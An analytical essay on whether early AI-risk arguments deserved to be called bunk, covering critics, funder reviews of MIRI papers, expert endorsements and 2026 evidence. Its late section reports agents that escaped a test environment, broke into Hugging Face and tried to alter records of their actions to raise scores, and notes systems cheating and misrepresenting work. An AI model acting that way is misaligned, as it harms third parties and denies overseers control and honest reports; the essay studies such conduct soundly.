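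Specialists can object to a paper even when its mathematics is sound. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results that its model Astra had produced on open problems, at a total computing cost of $2,000. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that specialists who went through the nearly 250-page paper objected to missing credit, not to errors in the proofs. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said a result on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016. Another result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, although OpenAI had first claimed that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, and it corrected the announcement.

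A reader using Aaronson's list might have marked the work down for not building on earlier research, but would have been wrong to infer that the theorems were false. The specialists could see what was missing because they knew the literature, which in one case they had written themselves.

An author can also write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that Lean accepts is much better evidence than a professional layout, because Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, however fluently the author writes. A reader still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the English one.

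That last task is the difficult one for the AI risk argument. Someone could have a machine prove a new power-seeking theorem and verify the proof in Lean. Thorstad could accept the proof, as he accepts Turner's, and still ask what it has to do with people losing control of the world.

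## What critics found when they read the arguments

Screening out outsiders saves scientists time only if somebody else reads the outsiders' arguments. In *What is bunk?*, Constantin pointed out that if all scientists judge outsiders by how far they are from the mainstream, being outside it carries no information about whether an outsider is right.

Suppose 100 specialists reject a claim and only one of them has read it. She rejects 90% of wrong claims and 20% of right ones, so her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, or 2/9, for the claim being right rather than wrong. If the other 99 repeat her verdict, the ratio for all 100 is still 2/9. Someone who took them for independent judges with her accuracy would calculate (2/9)¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. If she hadn't read it either, and all 100 would have rejected it whether or not it was right, the ratio would be 1.

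Specialists have little reason to volunteer for the reading. If it takes ten hours and the answer is worth one hour to each of 500 people, including the reader, the field gains 490 hours but the reader loses nine. The reader's reputation may also suffer, because colleagues start to wonder about anyone who takes a strange theory seriously. Constantin noted that if people refuse to trust anyone who considers a crackpot theory, they lose their own basis for rejecting it. She wanted more incentives for the "poor dogged sap" who spends hours refuting such theories. A commenter objected that someone who sets out to refute a claim is a bad source on whether it is true.

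Researchers who dismiss an argument without reading it are deciding how to spend their time, so their dismissal shouldn't count as a considered judgment that the claim is false. If 85 out of 100 researchers say an argument isn't worth their time, 10 have read it and disagree, and 5 have read it and agree, then the considered opinions are split 10 to 5, not 95 to 5. Those 15 may be unusual, since people tend to read what already interests them. The other 85 dismissals could still be useful evidence if the field had examined similar claims before, as physicists had before they ignored Clapham. But if those 85 researchers were only reacting to the text's odd venue, a person who has already marked it down for that reason learns nothing from them.

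### Karnofsky reads the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky read many of the arguments. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI risks, but he didn't consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

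Before writing *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky examined most of the Institute's publications, read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and talked at length with the Institute's supporters. He found its case "both wrong and poorly argued".

Karnofsky thought the Institute's remedy was itself dangerous. He imagined the Institute designing a superintelligent machine with goals it believed to be safe, writing a proof of this, and having 100 of the best-qualified people in the world check the proof. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if someone then switched the machine on. The proof might be wrong, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might misunderstand the world, and nobody would have tested any of this beforehand. In making this objection, Karnofsky accepted one of the main premises of the AI risk argument, that giving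 a machine the right goals is very hard.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine. He called Google Maps a *tool* because it works out the best route and shows it to the driver. An *agent* would work out the best action in the same way and then carry it out. He believed that people could build extremely capable tools, which would have no goals of their own and no reason to deceive anyone. People had often referred him to Omohundro's paper for the opposite view. But Omohundro had defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, so he had assumed what Karnofsky disputed.

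Finally, he thought the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to a machine that was better than people at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised software would first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He was over 90% confident that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would be irrelevant or nearly meaningless.

Karnofsky called the Institute's arguments "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible" and didn't claim to have refuted them. He still considered reducing extinction risk a promising cause for donors. He also had complaints about the organisation, including a theft of $118,803 in a year when its budget was $541,080. The theft is a good reason not to donate, but it has no bearing on whether machines could be dangerous.

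The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the Institute had not answered clearly in writing. A crank, as defined here, doesn't respond to correction, so his reply is evidence against that label. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised response, which would take a little over three hours. He didn't promise to read comments, because anyone could write one in a few minutes.

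### What the experts' silence meant

Another reason Karnofsky doubted the Institute's arguments in 2012 was that hardly any experts endorsed them. He assumed that any important subject has experts, so he concluded that they probably had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to publish them. He later described this reasoning in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he went on to run, is now called Coefficient Giving.

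He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered from them that, as Constantin had feared, their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk, or reluctant to discuss it because they worried about seeming unserious, without necessarily having concrete reasons for dismissing it.

The reaction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 changed Karnofsky's mind further. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was much like the Institute's, only clearer, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a good deal of praise, and friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. He didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his own argument about tools.

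Karnofsky used the book's popularity to judge whether experts had been keeping strong counterarguments to themselves, since a famous book would have given them a reason to publish. That is a narrower question than whether the book is right, for which popularity is poor evidence. He was still relying on his friends' impressions and his own view of which criticisms were any good.

He had also learned that in reinforcement learning it may be easier to build an agent than a tool, and that systems trained with modern methods are hard to inspect. By early 2015 he thought the risk was real, and he put it first in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He concluded that no academic field specialised in the subject, and decided to be slower in future to treat a lack of expert endorsements as a sign that an argument is invalid.

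### Later critics of the classic arguments

Other readers found weaknesses in the same book. Garfinkel, who later criticised Yudkowsky's forecasts, discussed the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in a July 2020 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He thought the arguments depended heavily on one system becoming vastly more capable in a short time. If progress is gradual, people will see smaller failures first and can learn from them.

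Garfinkel also doubted the step from what is possible to what is likely. Bostrom had argued that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. That may be true of possible machines, but engineers develop a machine's abilities and goals together. If a cleaning robot throws away jewellery with the rubbish, its makers will consider it unfinished. Garfinkel found several of the central concepts vague, but he still wanted more people to work on the risk.

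Thorstad examined one premise in much more detail in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He argued that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom had given far too little evidence that machines would keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate. Useful ideas tend to get harder to find. Economists have estimated that maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The slowest part of research can also limit progress. If machines did 90% of research instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster.

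Chalmers had supported the premise by pointing out that Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad replied that this comparison doesn't show that the gains would continue over many generations of machines. If he is right, the forecast of an intelligence explosion loses most of its support. The warning that AI could be dangerous is weakened less, because machines that improved slowly could also become dangerous, though people would have more time to notice.

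### The technical papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, and it got around Constantin's problem by commissioning people to read MIRI's work. MIRI supplied five recent papers and results on making future AI systems reliable. According to Open Philanthropy, four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers took part, and seven of the reviewers were computer science professors. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The outside reviewers judged how much progress the papers made, including what they showed about good reasoning when a system can't work out every consequence of what it knows. Only the advisers also judged how far the work might reduce the risks from AI, and nobody asked either group whether AI is dangerous.

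The reviewers answered separate questions about quality, significance and clarity. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much the answers could differ.

- One paper dealt with a program that must check a proof before it replaces itself with a new version. Gödel showed that a strong, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the researchers built a tower of assumptions in which each level can vouch for the one below. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. The two advisers doubted that future AI would reason by proving theorems, so they were much less excited about it as safety research.
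- Another asked how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to check, such as that a very distant digit of π is 7. The sensible answer is about 1 in 10. One outside reviewer thought the paper was clear and the theorems seemed correct, but that the method was hopelessly slow and the properties it guaranteed were not obviously the ones that mattered. The other wanted a clearer statement of the main result.
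- A third concerned predictions whose outcomes arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer found several faults in the proofs, including a step that treats a random quantity as if it were fixed, but suspected that the authors could repair them with considerable effort. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

Open Philanthropy called the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the first paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, which supports their doubt.

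MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and suggested that its explanations might be weak, or that the importance of the results might be hard to judge from the papers alone. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, its director, Soares (2016), replied to individual points. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, but then MIRI needed another way to show that the research was good.

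Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, much less than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It made the grant partly because MIRI had written in depth as early as 2001 about how hard it is to give an advanced AI the right goals. That work was presumably *Creating Friendly AI*, which failed the checks on its author, venue and formalism.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction". That result had not been written up in time for the outside reviewers in 2016. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, given its advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, which can be enough under the rule about *p* and *V*.

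### A referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal. The paper, by MIRI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), proposed a new account of rational choice. In one of its examples, a demon who predicts people very well offers you two transparent boxes. The left one holds $1,000. The right one holds a million dollars if the demon predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You see the million in the right box. On the standard theory, you should take both boxes, since you then get $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the $1,000, because people who take both usually find the right box empty. If the demon is right 99% of the time, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000.

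In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz called some of the theory's recommendations "insane". He thought someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar should obviously pay. But under the theory they should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz conceded that neither side could prove its view from neutral premises.

He didn't fault the paper for failing to convince him, since published papers rarely do. He thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, write it clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments, and that this one met only the first of these standards. For instance, the theory asks people to suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer it doesn't in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares didn't explain how to reason from that. By ordinary logic, anything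 follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the right box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

Schwarz recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round of review, and the editors rejected it. He has not softened his view, and has since added links to more cases that he thinks count against the theory.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* later noted that academic decision theorists had hardly discussed the theory in public, with one exception. The private reactions Lewis described may have been well founded, but nobody can check the reasons behind them. Schwarz published his reasons, so a defender of the theory can answer them.

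### Was "bunk" a fair prediction?

| Reader | Material | Clarity | Soundness | Importance | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The Institute's published case | Too vague to rebut | Thought it wrong | Promising cause, probably irrelevant theory | Considered the risk real by early 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | Five MIRI papers and results | Mixed | Mostly sound; faulty proofs in one paper | Limited | Larger grant in 2017, still sceptical |
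| Schwarz | The decision theory paper | Poor | Thought the theory wrong | A significant point | None |
| Garfinkel | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Vague concepts | Large gaps | Deserved more work | Put the risk at a few per cent in 2022 |
| Thorstad | Good, Chalmers and Bostrom | Clear enough to dispute in detail | Growth premise unsupported | Less reason for alarm | Still sceptical in 2026 |

Calling a claim bunk implies that nobody needs to study it, and in that sense the prediction was poor. Even the harshest of these readers found a significant point, a promising cause or a premise worth a journal article. Someone who had predicted only that the arguments would be unclear or mistaken would have been much more accurate. The formalism check, in particular, predicted Karnofsky's complaint that he couldn't pin the Institute down. It would have worked less well on MIRI's technical papers, which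 contained plenty of mathematics. Critics of those papers mainly doubted that the mathematics mattered.

It would help to compare these reviews with reviews of real cranks' work, but nobody has commissioned eight academics to review five papers on perpetual motion. A patient specialist might find an interesting point in some of those papers too.

The readers were also few, and some of them worked together. Dario Amodei and Nick Beckstead commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 post. In 2016 Amodei was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and Beckstead led its investigation, so the table's top two rows are closer to one opinion than to two. Karnofsky and his colleagues were funders who shared many of MIRI's values. Garfinkel worked at an Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and Thorstad had worked at another with close ties to effective altruism. Schwarz had no such connection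 but admired many of Yudkowsky's blog posts. Because these readers were sympathetic, their complaints about vagueness deserve more weight than their kind words about importance.

The table also leaves out anyone who started reading and gave up. A computer scientist who decided after twenty pages that *Creating Friendly AI* was worthless and stopped reading would have had little reason to publish a review.

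## Whether uptake by universities and laboratories changes the verdict

Only a handful of people published assessments of the early arguments, but many more have since taken up the subject. When someone still calls AI risk a crank idea, proponents can point to its *uptake*, meaning the later adoption of an idea by universities, journals, AI laboratories or public bodies.

Uptake began fairly early. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited both Omohundro's paper and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in its third edition, which came out at the end of 2009. The main steps after that were:

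- **2014 to 2017.** Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience, and in 2016 Russell founded a research centre on it at Berkeley. In January 2017 MIRI argued that the idea looked respectable even on the surface, and named ten researchers as examples, including Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.
- **May 2023.** Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Later that month he, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.
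- **May 2024.** Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 co-authors published an article on managing extreme AI risks in *Science*.
- **Early 2026.** The British government published the International AI Safety Report 2026. Bengio led the work, and about a hundred people contributed.
- **28 July 2026.** Employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) gives the number as 1,324.
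- **28 September 2026.** Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and 18 others asked whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, answer that preliminary evidence suggests they could. The first work they cite is Good's 1965 paper.

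Good's idea has also become an ordinary research topic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, quotes Good's famous passage as the origin of its subject.

### Specialists who disagree

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI. He told Forlini that people who work on AI safety usually "have an agenda to push".

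LeCun repeated his view in Seoul on 12 October 2026. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that today's systems aren't clever enough to control people, and that AI develops gradually in many areas, so a machine with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear. Both points are about the forecast of superintelligence. His only remarks on what such a machine would do were that developers can adjust language models so they don't give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than jet aircraft.

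The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to a narrower claim, made by Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 Coxon told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that Cooper needn't worry about that. Marcus accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. He thought Coxon was well placed to say what people at the two companies believe, but considered some of his other claims speculative or outside his expertise. Someone could agree with Marcus on all these points and still accept the AI risk argument, which doesn't set a date.

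Others became more worried in the same month. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

### Why the experts came round

A proponent could argue that scientists dismissed the early arguments because of how they looked, and that the arguments look different now because experts read them and found merit in them. They now have Turing Award winners as authors and have appeared in *Science*. On this view, anyone who judged the arguments by how they looked should now take them much more seriously.

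Many scientists judged the arguments by appearances, though Karnofsky, for one, had read a great deal before he rejected the Singularity Institute's case. The arguments now do much better on checks of author and venue. The size of the claim, which hasn't changed, was never a good reason to leave it unread.

It is unclear why the experts changed their minds. They may have read Bostrom and found him convincing. They may also have followed friends, pursued grants, or repeated what suited their employers. Or they may have been persuaded by watching AI systems improve, which would be a good reason to worry but little evidence about whether Yudkowsky had argued well in 2001.

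### Ten endorsements

The claim in the earlier invented example had failed four overlapping checks, and its odds of being right were 1 to 891. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse such a claim if it is right as if it is wrong, so that each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If ten experts endorse it independently, the odds become

1/891 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/891

and the claim has about a 53% chance of being right. Now suppose that the ten know one another, and that their endorsements together carry only the weight of three independent ones:

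1/891 × 2³ = 8/891

The chance is then about 0.9%. Someone who sees only the ten names can't tell which of these figures to use.

Counting only endorsements also leaves out the people who declined. Suppose the ratio of 2 arises because 40% of experts would endorse the claim if it were right and 20% if it were wrong. Each refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 60/80, or 3/4. If 30 independent experts considered the claim, and 10 endorsed it and 20 declined, the combined ratio is 2¹⁰ × (3/4)²⁰, or about 3.2, and the chance that the claim is right is under 0.4%. A signed letter doesn't show how many people read the draft carefully and decided not to sign.

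The endorsers of the AI risk argument are not independent. The September 2026 paper has 22 authors, seven of whom also wrote the 2024 article in *Science*. One of the 22, Pachocki, also signed the July letter. Another is Hilary Greaves, whose calculation with MacAskill about future lives came up in connection with Pascal's mugging.

Some founders of the laboratories also had ties to the early writers. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. LeCun pointed out to Forlini that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who founded Anthropic with her brother Dario and others. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, commented on Karnofsky's draft in 2012 and advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers in 2016. So two of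 the sceptical readers in the last section have close ties to a company whose leaders now warn about AI.

The endorsements still have some value despite these ties. People usually hear about an unfamiliar idea from someone they know, and a founder who heard about AI risk from Yudkowsky may still have thought hard about it. Also, not everyone on the list comes from the same circle. Andrew Barto, another of the 22, is a founder of reinforcement learning and spent his career at the University of Massachusetts.

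Horvitz is a more interesting case because, as president of the main American society for AI researchers, he had set up the 2009 panel that reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Seventeen years later he put his name to a paper that calls the possibility serious enough for urgent attention. His endorsement should count for more than one from someone who always liked the idea, because he would have been less likely to give it if the idea were wrong. But he may have been responding to recent progress rather than to anything Good or Omohundro wrote.

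### Money

Donors who already believed in the danger paid for much of the academic work on it. Russell's centre at Berkeley, for instance, started with a grant of about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Such a grant can affect the apparent consensus without changing any professor's opinion. If it goes to people who find the argument plausible, they hire students and write papers about it, while colleagues who find it implausible work on something else.

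The reply is that cancer charities do the same, and this isn't a reason to think cancer is harmless. The first researchers needed funding, and people who thought the subject was nonsense were unlikely to provide it. Researchers who wanted money could also earn far more by building AI systems than by studying their dangers. These points show that grants aren't evidence against the argument, but they don't make the recipients independent.

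Critics also suspect the companies' motives. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute reprinted in part, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The institute's director, Amba Kak, said that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Yampolskiy's rule about who may judge AI safety had the same weakness, since it also limited who counted as an expert.

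LeCun makes two complaints about AI companies' motives. TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja* reports that in the spring of 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives, because they have an interest in stressing how powerful their products are. He also worries that large firms will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. Yet he told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". These remarks are compatible, since customers may like a powerful product and dislike a deadly one. But if the warnings are terrible marketing, the wish to sell more AI doesn't explain them very well.

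The argument is also older than the companies. Yudkowsky had no AI product to sell in 2001, though his institute did need donations. Hinton had to leave a company to speak freely, and Bengio runs a non-profit laboratory. The September paper's industry authors signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), but they still have their shares and salaries. LeCun has an interest too. He founded a company, AMI Labs, and says that AI needs a new kind of system that understands the physical world.

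A reader can account for motives by asking whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false. If an executive would praise his models in any case, his praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader can ignore it without concluding that the models are weak. An executive who gives something up provides stronger evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause is expensive, so it is better evidence of what he believes than an interview, though his beliefs could still be mistaken.

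### What the universities adopted

Uptake supports the AI risk argument only if people took up that argument, not something else with a similar name. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research to see which dangers it deals with. They found 2,666 papers by searching two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after discarding those that were off topic or useful only in one narrow application.

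They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels on some pictures that make a program learn to classify pictures badly. Other groups deal with deliberate attacks on AI systems, poor monitoring, or robots that cause harm while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, which they call undesirable behaviour, is closest to the six early texts. It includes work on machines that rewrite their own code, tamper with their rewards or resist correction. Only some of its papers directly discuss a danger to human existence.

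The review probably makes the original argument look rarer than it was. One of the search terms was "robust", which statisticians use for methods that cope with noise, so it would have brought in many papers on noise. The databases leave out the forums where proponents of the argument publish, and the review picked up preprints only through citations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps. The search also ended before most of the uptake described above.

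They don't want researchers to ignore existential risk, but they think treating it as the whole of AI safety puts off people who care about safety and doubt the predictions. They would like researchers to see the field as a continuation of older work on safe aircraft and medicines. Whether or not they are right, their figures show that growth in AI safety research can't be used to measure growth in agreement with Omohundro, since a paper on mislabelled pictures, for example, doesn't endorse his view of what a chess robot would do.

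The other documents vary in how much of the argument their supporters had to accept. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI said in a company statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. A person could sign such a letter out of concern about jobs or cyberattacks. Contributing to the International AI Safety Report doesn't imply belief in an AI takeover either, since its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology.

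The September paper is closest to the original argument. It describes machines designing better machines, people losing control of them and, at the extreme, human extinction. But Chan and colleagues say that much remains uncertain, and they ask policymakers to prepare for the possibility. Yudkowsky's virtual certainty that everyone will die has spread much less widely.

### Aaronson's four reasons

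Few endorsers list what changed their minds, but Aaronson, whose checklists for mathematics appeared earlier, came close. Aaronson, in *Book Review* (2019), discussed a book about the rationalists by Tom Chivers and explained why he had moved closer to them over the previous few years. He had known Yudkowsky since about 2006. He had thought of machines that turn everything into paperclips as a distraction from climate change, and what he saw as the cultish side of the community had repelled him. Four things had since altered his attitude:

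| Reason | Is it evidence about AI risk? |
|---|---|
| Members of the community defended him when a personal comment he had written drew furious criticism online | No. It is a social tie, and Aaronson says that it couldn't tell him anything about dangerous AI |
| Deep learning made astounding progress | Yes, for the forecast. It persuaded him that human-level AI in his lifetime was a real possibility |
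| Scott Alexander wrote a blog that was full of data, doubt and humour | Hardly. It counts against the charge that the community is a cult |
| AI risk researchers published papers that interested him, at about the time his former student Christiano joined the field | Partly. The papers showed that there were problems to work on, but the student is a social tie |

Only the progress in deep learning is directly relevant to a premise of the AI risk argument, and Aaronson could have learned about it without meeting any rationalists. That progress made powerful machines seem more likely but didn't show what their goals would be.

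A commenter noticed the same thing. He sympathised with Aaronson over the online attacks, but thought that kindness and good blog posts were reasons to join a social club, not an intellectual movement. The criticism is a little unfair, because Aaronson was explaining how he came to feel at home with a group and didn't claim that the risk was real. He wrote that he still didn't know whether a misaligned AI would threaten civilisation in his lifetime, or even in the next 500 years.

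In 2022 he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI for a time. Someone who knew only that might have counted him as an expert who had read the arguments and found them sound. His own account shows how much besides the arguments can influence such a change, and most of the people who signed the 2026 letter have not published a similar account.

### New evidence

Yudkowsky's rule about argument and authority implies that a reader who understands what convinced Hinton learns little more from the fact that he is convinced. So it is usually better to ask endorsers for their evidence than to count them. The September paper gives quite a lot of evidence, much of which didn't exist when the six early texts appeared.

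Good's mechanism needs machines that help design better machines. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic produced this figure about itself and published it on its own site, so outsiders can't easily check it. The paper also reports that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 can't complete some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can.

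The paper has evidence on Thorstad's objection too. He argued that ideas get harder to find, so machines that improve themselves would soon slow down. Economists describe the balance with a number *r*, usually defined as how many times the efficiency of software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency also doubles the workforce. Each doubling of the workforce then takes

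2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1/2, the factor is 2, so every doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. If *r* is 1, the factor is 1 and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, which give a factor between about 89% and 72%. They calculate that if *r* stayed at such levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

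Other obstacles may well hinder an explosion driven by software alone, and the estimates rest on little data. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If their experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited evidence suggests that such an explosion is impossible, but nobody knows yet whether they have to. Long training runs could also slow the process. According to the paper, automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion.

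Despite these doubts, the argument has changed in kind, because people can now try to measure *r*, whereas Chalmers had to assume that the gains wouldn't shrink too fast. A careful study that found a value of 0.6 would count heavily against the forecast but not much against the warning, which depends on what capable machines do, not on how quickly they arrive.

### The agents that exceeded their authority

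The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the warning. In the best-known one, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents communicated with one another, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. Axios reports that they were trying to score higher on the tests.

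LeCun blames the engineers. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the isolated environments meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable. He may be right, but his description partly supports the AI risk argument, whose basic worry is that a machine will do what people asked by means they never intended.

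People can easily fit an argument to events afterwards, so it helps to use a list from before 2026. In its 2017 reply to Cegłowski, MIRI named five propositions and said that giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to his side:

| MIRI's proposition, in short | Do the incidents support it? |
|---|---|
| A machine can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent | Somewhat. Skilled agents did things that their makers had not authorised |
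| More computing ability brings more power | A little. The agents got access that people meant to deny them, but one incident doesn't compare strong agents with weak ones |
| Machines can improve themselves in a loop, with doubling times closer to weeks than years | No |
| Companies have strong reasons to build agents that pursue assigned goals | Yes, but the companies' ordinary business shows this without any incident |
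| A general problem-solver is easier to build without empathy than with it | Hardly. Nobody learned from the incidents what building in empathy would take |

The incidents also support Omohundro to some extent. The agents sought access and information because these helped with the task, and nobody had to make them want either. This shows machines seeking a kind of power, but it doesn't show Thorstad's much stronger claim that they will seek it until humanity has permanently lost control. The reports describe agents trying to raise a test score, with no sign that they wanted to rule anyone.

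Containment failed, which supports the premise that people may be unable to contain a capable machine. If LeCun is right, though, the containment was poor. People also discovered the break-in and responded to it. The incidents fit Garfinkel's picture of gradual progress, with smaller failures first, at least as well as they fit a sudden jump to superintelligence.

So the incidents should raise a reader's confidence in the argument, though perhaps not by much. Suppose such an incident had a 90% chance of happening by now if the argument is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong, because careless engineering can cause one either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. A reader whose odds were 8 to 891 after the ten connected endorsements would move to 12 to 891, a probability of about 1.3%. Someone who had been sure that AI systems would never act outside their instructions should change their mind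 much more.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, so some people probably signed it because of the break-in. A reader who counts the break-in as evidence and also gives those signatures full weight is counting some of the same evidence twice.

### A dismissal in 2005

Suppose that in 2005 someone sent an AI researcher a link to *Creating Friendly AI*, and she closed the page after a minute. A fair judge should consider only what she could have known then, which excludes the later progress in deep learning, the estimates of *r* and the incidents of 2026.

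She could see that the author was self-taught, that the institute had published its own work, and that the claim was enormous. She would have been right to doubt the author's apparent forecast that superhuman AI would probably arrive by about 2010. She may also have received many similar documents. If she received 50 a year and each took ten hours, they would have taken 500 hours, or a quarter of her working time, and most would have been worthless. By the rule about *p* and *V*, she could reasonably have declined to spend the time.

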